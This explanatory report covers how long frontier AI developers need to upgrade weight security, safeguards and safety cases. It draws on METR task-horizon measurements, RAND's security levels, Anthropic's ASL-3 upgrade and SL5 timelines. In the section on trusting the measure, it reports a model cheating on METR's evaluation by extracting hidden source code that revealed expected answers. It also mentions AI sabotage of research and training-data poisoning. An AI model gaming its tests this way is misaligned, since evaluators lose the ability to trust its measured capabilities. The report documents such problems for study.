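# How long frontier AI developers need to upgrade security, safeguards and safety cases, or to halt

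## Lead times, frontier developers and the growth of AI task horizons

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies that file can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. So when a model becomes able to do serious damage, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon, its developer needs tighter security around the weights and stronger safeguards. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that keep people from using the model to cause serious harm and keep the model from causing such harm itself. These protections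 take time to build, and AI models keep improving in the meantime.

Most of the large developers have published safety frameworks, which tie capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) to the protections required at each level. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve cover safeguards on deployed models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine define capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

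OpenAI's framework ties safeguards and security controls to a model's capabilities. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI commits to having suitable security controls in place while it develops such a model, and safeguards before it deploys it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release.

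A framework of this kind requires protection to be in place before deployment, but it does not affect how long the protection takes. If the model is ready before the protection, the developer must hold the model back, break its own policy or rewrite it. Breaking the policy can also be illegal in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

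### Lead time and warning time

The lead time of a protective measure runs from the event that should prompt it until someone has confirmed that the measure works. It has four parts: noticing the need, deciding to act, carrying out the work, and checking the result. People who ask how long an upgrade takes usually mean only the time to carry out the work. The other parts can be short, but they almost always take some time. A developer that skips the check does not know whether the measure works.

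Even detecting that a new model is more capable takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR evaluates a new model. Staff first set up access and try the model on a small set of tasks to find the software tools that suit it. They then launch about a thousand runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. This estimate is for an outside evaluator measuring general ability, and tests for a specific danger may take more or less time.

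Noticing and deciding can also be hard to separate. Anthropic's framework, in the version effective from July 2026, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, read METR's outside assessment of the company and concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Because expected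 progress counts, the clock can start before any model has shown the ability in a test.

Warning time runs from when a developer first has good grounds to expect a dangerous capability until that capability arrives. If a measure's lead time, L, is no greater than the warning time, W, a developer that starts at once will have the protection ready when the capability appears. If L is greater, there is a gap of L − W during which the developer must either hold the model back or run it with too little protection. For example, a measure that takes twelve months, begun on five months' warning, leaves a gap of seven months.

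Lead time depends on the measure and the organisation carrying it out, so a developer can shorten it by preparing. Warning time depends on how fast AI improves and how well anyone can predict the improvement, and a single company can lengthen it only by forecasting better or slowing its own work. Judging whether a lead time is long or short therefore requires an estimate of how fast AI is improving.

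### How METR measures task horizons

The most widely used measure of that pace is the task horizon, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs rather than how long the model takes. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully.

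METR starts from a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score automatically. In one of them, the job is to speed up a Python program by adapting it to run on a graphics processor, which takes a human specialist about eight hours. For most tasks METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the work under the same instructions as the model, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then makes six independent attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

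P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as t increases, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

A model with a two-hour horizon can do only some two-hour jobs. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These times are for a capable newcomer. Someone who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

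The horizons of the best models have grown roughly exponentially with release date, so their growth can be summarized by a doubling time, the number of months in which the best horizon doubles. In March 2025, METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, it estimated about 130 days, or a little over four months, for models released since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, revised the estimate again. The doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, according to a report by the news site The Information, which Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A doubling time of D months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/D) in a year, so the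 three estimates correspond to growth of about 3.3-fold, 7-fold and 10-fold a year.

The two estimates are not directly comparable, so they do not show that the doubling time halved in twenty months. The first averages over six years, including slow early ones that the second leaves out, and METR changed its tasks between the two. Some of the acceleration is still real. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to the time of writing. The research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several other metrics at about the time the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

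The newest published horizon is about one human work week. Faisal, again citing The Information, reports it for recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### How far to trust the measure

That figure is much less certain than it looks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and by February 2026 the best models could complete nearly all the tasks even in the enlarged suite. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there is little data to fix the midpoint of the curve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that there are few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guessed than measured. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude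 Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added that model to its public chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November suite has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates too.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) when the cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes.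 METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still judged, based on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend, that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, and the doubling time is unaffected. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling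 time. METR may, for instance, have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons shifts the date at which models reach a given task length by only about four months.

Equal doublings of a time horizon may not reflect equal gains in AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without the usual assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doubling times that include this range therefore need care, because horizons could grow there with little improvement in ability.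 Outside the range, where the best models now are, Fithian finds the usual assumption close to right.

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Faisal puts these real-work horizons at about 16 and 9 minutes respectively. Part of the gap is to be expected, because real work depends on context that METR's tasks deliberately leave out, and METR itself has found that models do worse on messier tasks and under holistic grading. It is harder to dismiss Naam's other finding, that between June and October 2026 the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew far more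 slowly than the extrapolations implied.

METR's November update suggests the same about judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful, though the best newer models came much closer than models from a year earlier.

How much this matters for lead times depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer system resembles METR's tasks fairly closely, since the exploit either works or does not, so it is prudent to plan for that danger using the fast doubling time. The fast doubling time may overstate the pace for the automation of AI research, which needs judgment about what to try next. The horizon is not itself a capability threshold in either case, because no particular number of hours marks the point at which a model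 becomes dangerous, and a doubling of the horizon does not mean that the danger has doubled. The doubling time is useful for estimating how far general ability is likely to move while a developer is busy with other work.

Task horizons have also tended to grow faster than informed forecasters expected. In January 2026 Cotra's central forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The work-week horizon reported in November is roughly 40 hours, though it was measured on a different set of tasks. A developer that had planned its protections around her central forecast would have had less warning than it expected.

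Four lead times have to be compared with the pace at which AI task horizons are growing. Securing model weights against the most capable states means reaching the top of a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, and involves hardware, buildings and staff as well as software. Changing a model's safeguards can range from adjusting a filter to retraining the model. Building a credible safety case means assembling a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Halting means stopping a deployment that customers may depend on, or a training run already under way, and confirming that it has stopped.

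## Security levels for model weights and where developers stand

RAND's scale grades a system by the strongest attacker it can probably keep out. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time, money and prior access behind them, and set a security level for each class. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the definitions.

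| Level | Attacker the system should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
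| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders don't fit their row well, because they have far less money and expertise than a criminal group but already have access. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team. The budgets also understate what states can do. A state agency can reuse hacking tools it has already built, so one more operation costs it little. It can also intercept communications and give its people legal cover. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones.

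### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

SL1 and SL2 are ordinary good security practice, applied everywhere. The developer updates software promptly, requires a second factor at login, keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops, and pays outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. These measures do little to stop a dishonest employee, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

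At SL3, the defender has to assume that the attacker is already partly inside, as an employee, through an employee's account, or through an unreported software flaw. RAND's main remedy is to reduce the number of ways to reach the weights. Fewer people have access, and sensitive steps need approval from more than one of them. Researchers use the model through a hardened interface, a small, heavily reviewed program that makes the weights difficult to copy. The developer also runs an insider-threat detection programme, plants decoys for intruders, and asks an elite outside team to try to break in, with access to its designs and code. An attacker should have to defeat two independent layers of defence.

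SL4 requires four layers of security, and at the critical points the developer cannot rely on software or general-purpose hardware. One new measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a thief needs either a fast connection or a lot of time. Moving two terabytes in 60 days takes an average rate of about 390 kilobytes a second. If a device on the outgoing line holds traffic well below that rate, even an attacker who controls every computer inside cannot get the whole file out over the network in that time.

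RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The dispute is easier to understand given how much data AI services send. A thousand customers who each receive 400 bytes of text a second, or about 70 words, together use 400 kilobytes a second, and the large services have vastly more customers. So a cap that suits an isolated research cluster may be far too tight for the machines that serve the public, which also hold the weights.

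SL4 also calls for confidential computing. Encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder on that computer can then read them. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted in memory, and only a sealed part of the processor can decrypt them, after proving that it runs approved code. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use. Under SL4, staff also may not bring their own devices near the equipment, and the developer vets its investors and occasionally tests employees' integrity.

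SL5 requires developers to keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where a model is in production use. Nobody may enter the facility unsupervised. Hardware and software come only from the developer or from extremely reliable suppliers, and engineers verify key chips mathematically. They also add noise and delays so that outsiders cannot infer secrets from power use, timing or radio emissions. RAND calls for eight independent layers of security and the same protection as top-secret intelligence. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve, because nobody knew how to serve a model to customers under these conditions and some of the necessary equipment did not exist. It expected that developers would need help from the national security community and that parts of the work could take years.

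### Why a claim to SL4 is hard to check

RAND defines each security level by the class of attackers that a system at that level can stop. The measures above come from RAND's benchmarks, which estimate the minimum such a system would need. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer could therefore reach SL4 with somewhat different measures, or adopt every listed measure and still fall short, for instance because someone left a poorly guarded second copy of the weights on another server. Auditors can check whether a developer has adopted the measures, but that alone does not show that it has reached SL4.

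The experts also disagree on what the list should contain. They agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. Their disagreement on SL4 and SL5 was conceptual. Some held that the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They differed as well on how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens.

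A realistic test would help, but it would be very expensive because the definition of SL4 assumes an attacker with a hundred people working for a year, $10 million and state infrastructure. A private testing team can't legally tap a telephone network or bribe a supplier's engineers, and a full-scale test would add a year to the lead time. Smaller tests can show that a system falls below SL4, but a system that passes them may still be vulnerable to an SL4 attacker. The absence of known breaches is also weak evidence of security, since according to RAND most advanced intrusions persist for years before anyone discovers them.

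RAND describes SL4 as a system that can "likely" thwart most standard operations by leading states, but gives no probability. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, adapts the scale by requiring a 95% chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. Even a system that good would have only a 60% chance (0.95^10) of surviving ten independent attempts and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because defenders fix what they find and attackers learn from failure. But a developer that several states are targeting needs a much better defence than "likely" suggests.

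Security levels apply to individual systems, and a company has several. RAND distinguishes systems for training, research, internal use, serving customers over the internet, and running copies on another organisation's premises. A company might have SL4 protection in one of these and SL2 in another, and a sensible attacker would target the second. A statement that a developer "is at SL3" therefore means little unless it covers every place where the weights exist.

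### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A developer also has to protect its algorithmic secrets, meaning the techniques and know-how that make its models better or cheaper to train. These are far smaller than weights. Dean compares stealing one kilobyte of the month's most valuable ideas with stealing two terabytes of weights. He puts the difference at around a million times, but on his figures it is about two billion. Limiting outgoing data may stop someone from stealing the weights, but it can't stop an employee from leaving with ideas short enough to remember.

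Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define a separate set of five levels for secrets. They use the same five classes of attacker and assume that the developer already protects its weights to a suitable level. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about staff who talk too freely at conferences or in bars, former employees, and recruits whom an adversary has placed or bribed. The main defence is compartmentalisation, so that no one person knows the whole recipe. This interferes with research much more than guarding the weights does, because researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different teams. A developer might therefore reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only level 2 for its secrets.

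The two thefts also do different damage. Anyone with the computers to run stolen weights can use them immediately. Stolen training methods are useful only to a thief with computing power, data and skilled engineers, but such a thief can apply them to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A state that steals the methods could therefore build its own dangerous model even if the original weights were protected at SL5.

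### Anthropic's ASL-3 upgrade

Among security upgrades by frontier developers, Anthropic's move to ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, has the best-documented dates. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy, so readers can follow the standard from definition to activation (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic defined ASL-3 in the first version of the policy, on September 19, 2023. The standard required security that would make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and let states steal them only at significant expense. On October 15, 2024, Anthropic rewrote the standard to specify outcomes instead of particular controls, and published a non-binding list of the controls it planned. Employees would lose standing access to the weights and get temporary access only with a colleague's approval. Their computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would also plant fake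 weights to lure intruders and have specialists sweep its offices for listening devices. It said many of the security measures were already in place.

The 2024 version also said the standard was meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that attack widely without picking a target. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups able to build novel attacks from unknown software flaws.

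On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard had previously expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 22, Anthropic activated ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4, together with new filters against misuse. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold, though it had not established that it had. It described more than a hundred security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

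Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the narrowing in its changelog. The biological threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which broadly defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft, and relatively few employees would be capable of theft in any case. For the automation of AI research, Anthropic was concerned about sabotage by the AI system, which does not depend on stolen weights.

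Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected within days of the activation. He pointed out that the excluded group included employees with access to systems that process the weights, who could be a large share of the technical staff. He also argued that a safety policy does not work if the company weakens a standard at the last minute in order to meet it. The timing supports the second complaint, although it does not prove that Anthropic would have missed the earlier standard. Anthropic's argument also has a gap, because a single thief who publishes the file gives everyone a model without safeguards. The small number of possible thieves therefore limits the probability of the harm but not its size. And as RAND observes, controls on insiders also work against outsiders who have taken over an insider's account, so dropping insiders from the standard may weaken it against hackers too.

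The change also means that ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3 despite the similar names. SL3 covers insiders up to and including a senior researcher, but ASL-3 does not have to.

Anthropic's upgrade took 20 months from the definition of the standard to its activation, and about seven months from the publication of the list of controls. Neither figure measures exactly how long the work took, because Anthropic had started before it published the list, it had judged for most of the period that no model needed the standard yet, and the target changed just before the end. Anthropic also decided for itself when it had met the standard. The upgrade is decent evidence that a well-funded developer can put a large set of controls against non-state attackers into operation within two years. We can infer very little from it about how long SL4 would take.

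### Where developers stand late in 2026

In the version of its policy effective from July 8, 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the few specialists able to design novel biological or chemical weapons, and for models that automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic will not commit to SL4 on its own, arguing that if one developer paused to build protections while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It does promise to delay its work if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

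This matters more since November 10, when Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic thinks the industry should now have security at about SL4 for such models. Its promises for itself at that threshold are different: ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, central logs of all critical AI development that AI systems search for threats, and published risk reports. It had launched the research projects by April 2026. In its policy, Anthropic neither claims to have reached SL4 nor sets a date for doing so.

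OpenAI doesn't use RAND's levels. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework describes the kinds of security controls required for models at the High threshold, such as layered defences, tightly managed access and regular external audits, but leaves the standard for Critical models to be specified later. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025, which implies that it considers its security good enough for that threshold, though outsiders can't tell which RAND level this corresponds to.

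Google DeepMind does use the scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) recommends SL2 for models that give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. These are targets for particular capabilities, not evidence of the security the company has achieved. Developers also set different targets for the same danger. For help with biological weapons, Google DeepMind recommends SL2, which does not protect against insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 covers at least the less sophisticated ones.

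Outside estimates of developers' security levels are scarce and mostly old. In April 2025 Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 for weights and thought Google might be at SL3. He assumed that about a thousand employees at the leading companies could interact with the weights in their daily research, which would make SL3's insider controls very hard to achieve. His estimate for Anthropic may now be too low, since he was judging from the outside and ASL-3 came a month later. He also expected American developers to reach SL3 during 2026. The public record suggests that the leading developers are somewhere around SL2 or SL3, and none has given outsiders reason to believe it has reached SL4.

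### Two incidents in October 2026

Two events in autumn 2026 gave outsiders rare evidence of how well developers' defences work, although neither involved the systems that store model weights.

In late October, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the security start-up Cathedral had used AI agents to find paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. The agents got in through other companies' software. They reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). Anthropic said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off the access the same day. It also said that nobody had reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. The two companies disagree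 about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral broke the rules for outside testers (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026).

RAND allows even an amateur attacker a few days, and this intrusion took only twelve hours, so the business systems were evidently not hard to enter for an attacker with capable AI agents. RAND expects a developer at SL3 to hold its suppliers to its own security standard, but Cathedral got in through suppliers' software. Pay records and job offers would also help a spy identify employees worth bribing, and chat messages could contain algorithmic secrets. The intrusion does not show that Cathedral could have reached the weights, which should be protected by separate controls. The weights stayed untouched, but this is weak evidence that those controls are strong, since an SL3 attacker would have had months.

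The other case began at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and is described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays a Justice Department press release. On about September 30, OpenAI staff found a recording device that someone had plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room about two days earlier. Cameras had filmed an engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. On October 5, prosecutors allege, he went in and appeared to look behind the television, and security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere. The FBI arrested him on October 9. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November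 that he had pleaded not guilty.

If the allegations are true, this was an attack on secrets rather than weights, since a microphone in a meeting room can pick up plans and methods but cannot copy terabytes of data. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed the weights. OpenAI found the device within about two days, which is a good result for the kind of physical sweep that RAND lists under SL3, but it doesn't show whether other devices remain undetected. The suspect had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and a technical employee with a year at the company is the kind of insider that SL3 has to stop.

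## How long it takes to reach the highest security levels

No developer has reached SL5, so every published timeline for reaching it is a forecast or a target. These timelines range from three months to five years, and their starting points and endpoints differ.

### What the estimates assume

In 2024, RAND listed eight urgent security measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access and running an insider-threat programme. Drawing on expert interviews, it estimated that a company that prioritised these measures, which are mainly SL3, could complete most of them within about a year. Anthropic's ASL-3 upgrade took about seven months from publication of the list of controls to activation, which suggests that a year is realistic, at least for a company whose standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders.

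RAND's second figure is for the measures needed against the most capable attackers, which it said may take "significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop, implement and deploy. The number is only an example. RAND used several rounds of expert scoring to estimate which attacks each class of attacker could carry out, but it describes no similar exercise for durations. It also did not say how much effort the five years assume, and it was unsure that anyone would do the work without outside prompting. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also gives five years, but this may repeat RAND's figure.

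Dean's April 2025 forecast gives a much shorter time, about 12 months from SL3 to SL5. In its scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, the US government finds out within a month, and a top-priority government effort follows. China reaches SL5 a few months before the United States because it has already gathered its AI work in one development zone. Dean assumes that both sides have AI systems with superhuman skill in cybersecurity. He also assumes that growing model weights help defenders, although elsewhere he expects weights to shrink after early 2027 as algorithms improve. The 12 months cover only the weights. Protecting algorithmic secrets at the same level takes until 2028, after the company has cut the staff with broad access to them from about 2,000 to about 100.

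Dean based several of his forecasts partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. He reports a consensus that companies would probably need government help to implement SL5, and "some consensus" that it would take top-priority government assistance and more than six months. That is as consistent with three years as with his estimate of 12 months. Respondents also largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried about theft than security professionals in general, so the polls are better evidence of what these specialists believe than of how long the work takes.

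In 2025 the think tank IFP published *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, in which Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report on model weights, proposed a national programme to reach that level. He wrote that if national security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, the United States would be years away from being able to do it. Under his proposal, two White House bodies would coordinate defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies over "the next 2–3 years". The work would cover hardware, software, staff, facilities and shared services such as government teams that attack the systems to test them. The full-scale data centres alone would need tens of billions of dollars.

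Nevo's two-to-three-year programme is meant to give the government and companies the tools to reach SL5 quickly if they later decide they need it. He does not promise a working SL5 data centre at the end of it. For new security hardware, he aims for at least level 5 on the nine-level scale that US agencies use to rate a technology's maturity. At that level, engineers have tested components in realistic conditions but have not yet put a complete system into service.

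The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, similarly wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of choosing to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a first draft of the requirements for SL5. About a hundred people worked on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft covers only the measures with the longest lead times and presents them as additions to a widely used catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency.

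The six-month figure is also a target, which the Institute for Security and Technology puts at three to six months in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft standard contains no schedule for those months, and no developer can rehearse the upgrade until the slow parts exist. The date for having those parts ready may also have slipped a little. In *Security*, a talk published in May 2025, Thiergart wanted the option of SL5 within three years, "ideally shorter", and said that the main infrastructure work had to happen in one to two years.

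| Source | Time | Basis | Starting point | End point | Effort assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | About 1 year | Expert interviews | Company security in 2024 | Most of eight urgent measures in place | Company makes it a priority |
| RAND | "E.g., five years" | Expert interviews | 2024 | Measures against the strongest states deployed | Not stated |
| Dean | About 12 months | Scenario forecast, partly informed by polls | SL3 in early 2027 | SL5 for weights | Top-priority government effort, superhuman AI |
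| Nevo | 2–3 years | Policy proposal | 2025 | Tools for reaching SL5 | National programme |
| Thiergart and colleagues | 6 months | Target | Slow parts ready by 2028 or 2029 | SL5 in operation | Years of preparation |

Estimates for SL4 alone are scarcer. In Dean's scenario, the leading American company adopts SL4 in 2027 as an emergency response to the theft, on its way to SL5. RAND's examples of measures that could take years include physical limits on how fast data can leave. It first requires these limits at SL4, so some of the five years applies to SL4 too. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that the most advanced developers might already be working on parts of SL4. Moving from SL3 to SL4 probably takes more than a year and less time than reaching SL5, but nobody has offered good evidence for a narrower range.

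### Why the slow parts resist hurry

The longer estimates depend on work that a company can't buy at short notice. Thiergart and colleagues explain why each part of this work needs to start early, but neither they nor Nevo gives durations for comparable government or data-centre projects, so we don't know how many months each part would take.

Buildings are the most obvious example. The draft standard borrows from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that handle its most sensitive information. Every system with a network path to the protected models has to be in such a room, including the computers that researchers use in a city office. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, that has to stay intact where pipes and ducts pass through. Shielding blocks radio emissions, and dedicated power equipment stops an eavesdropper from inferring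 the computers' activity from the electricity supply. The racks that run the protected models need their own shielding to cut emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

Much of this protection is part of the structure, so builders have to include it from the start. Adding it to a working data centre would mean rebuilding around machines the company needs every day. Security also affects the choice of site, since guards may have to respond to an alarm within five minutes.

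Nevo proposes first studying whether existing government and commercial buildings could be converted, then setting up small pilot facilities, and only then building at full scale. The pilots could run a finished model but not train a new one. A government could take these steps at the same time, but it would then start full-scale construction before the pilots had shown which designs work. Inspection also takes time. Thiergart and colleagues would let a company's own chief security officer certify the building, which should be quicker than waiting for a government inspector, but they leave open whether such a certificate would be meaningful.

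Chips may take longer still. At SL5, the AI chip has to keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the computer around it, listens to the cables between chips or opens the machine. Engineers have to design these protections into the chip before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop and that a customer who arrives late can't influence the design.

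The chips now on sale don't meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected part of the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, whereas the draft requires the AI chip to do both itself. Commercial designs also aren't meant to defend against physical attacks. Another remaining gap is that an attacker could leak data by combining operations that are each approved. The developer can partly close this gap without waiting for the manufacturer by restricting the chip to larger blocks of code that engineers have verified in advance, but this makes the software more complicated. Even when a better chip is available, those already installed will lack its protections, so the developer will still have to obtain enough new ones to train and run its best model.

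Even if a chip's design is secure, someone in the factory could add a hidden backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The developer therefore has to trace who made each part, as far as the fourth or fifth tier of suppliers. It also has to write security requirements into contracts, get its suppliers to impose them on their own subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. How long this takes depends mostly on other companies. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to solve this by moving production to the United States. Private companies can use a US programme that certifies trusted chip factories only if they are working for the government.

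Thiergart and colleagues also treat training data as a supply. An attacker can plant text or code that makes a model misbehave later, so the developer has to keep incoming data in an isolated area until it has been screened. Reliable screening against a skilled attacker is the hardest item to schedule because it is an unsolved research problem, and a company can't set a date for a scientific result the way it can order a building four years ahead.

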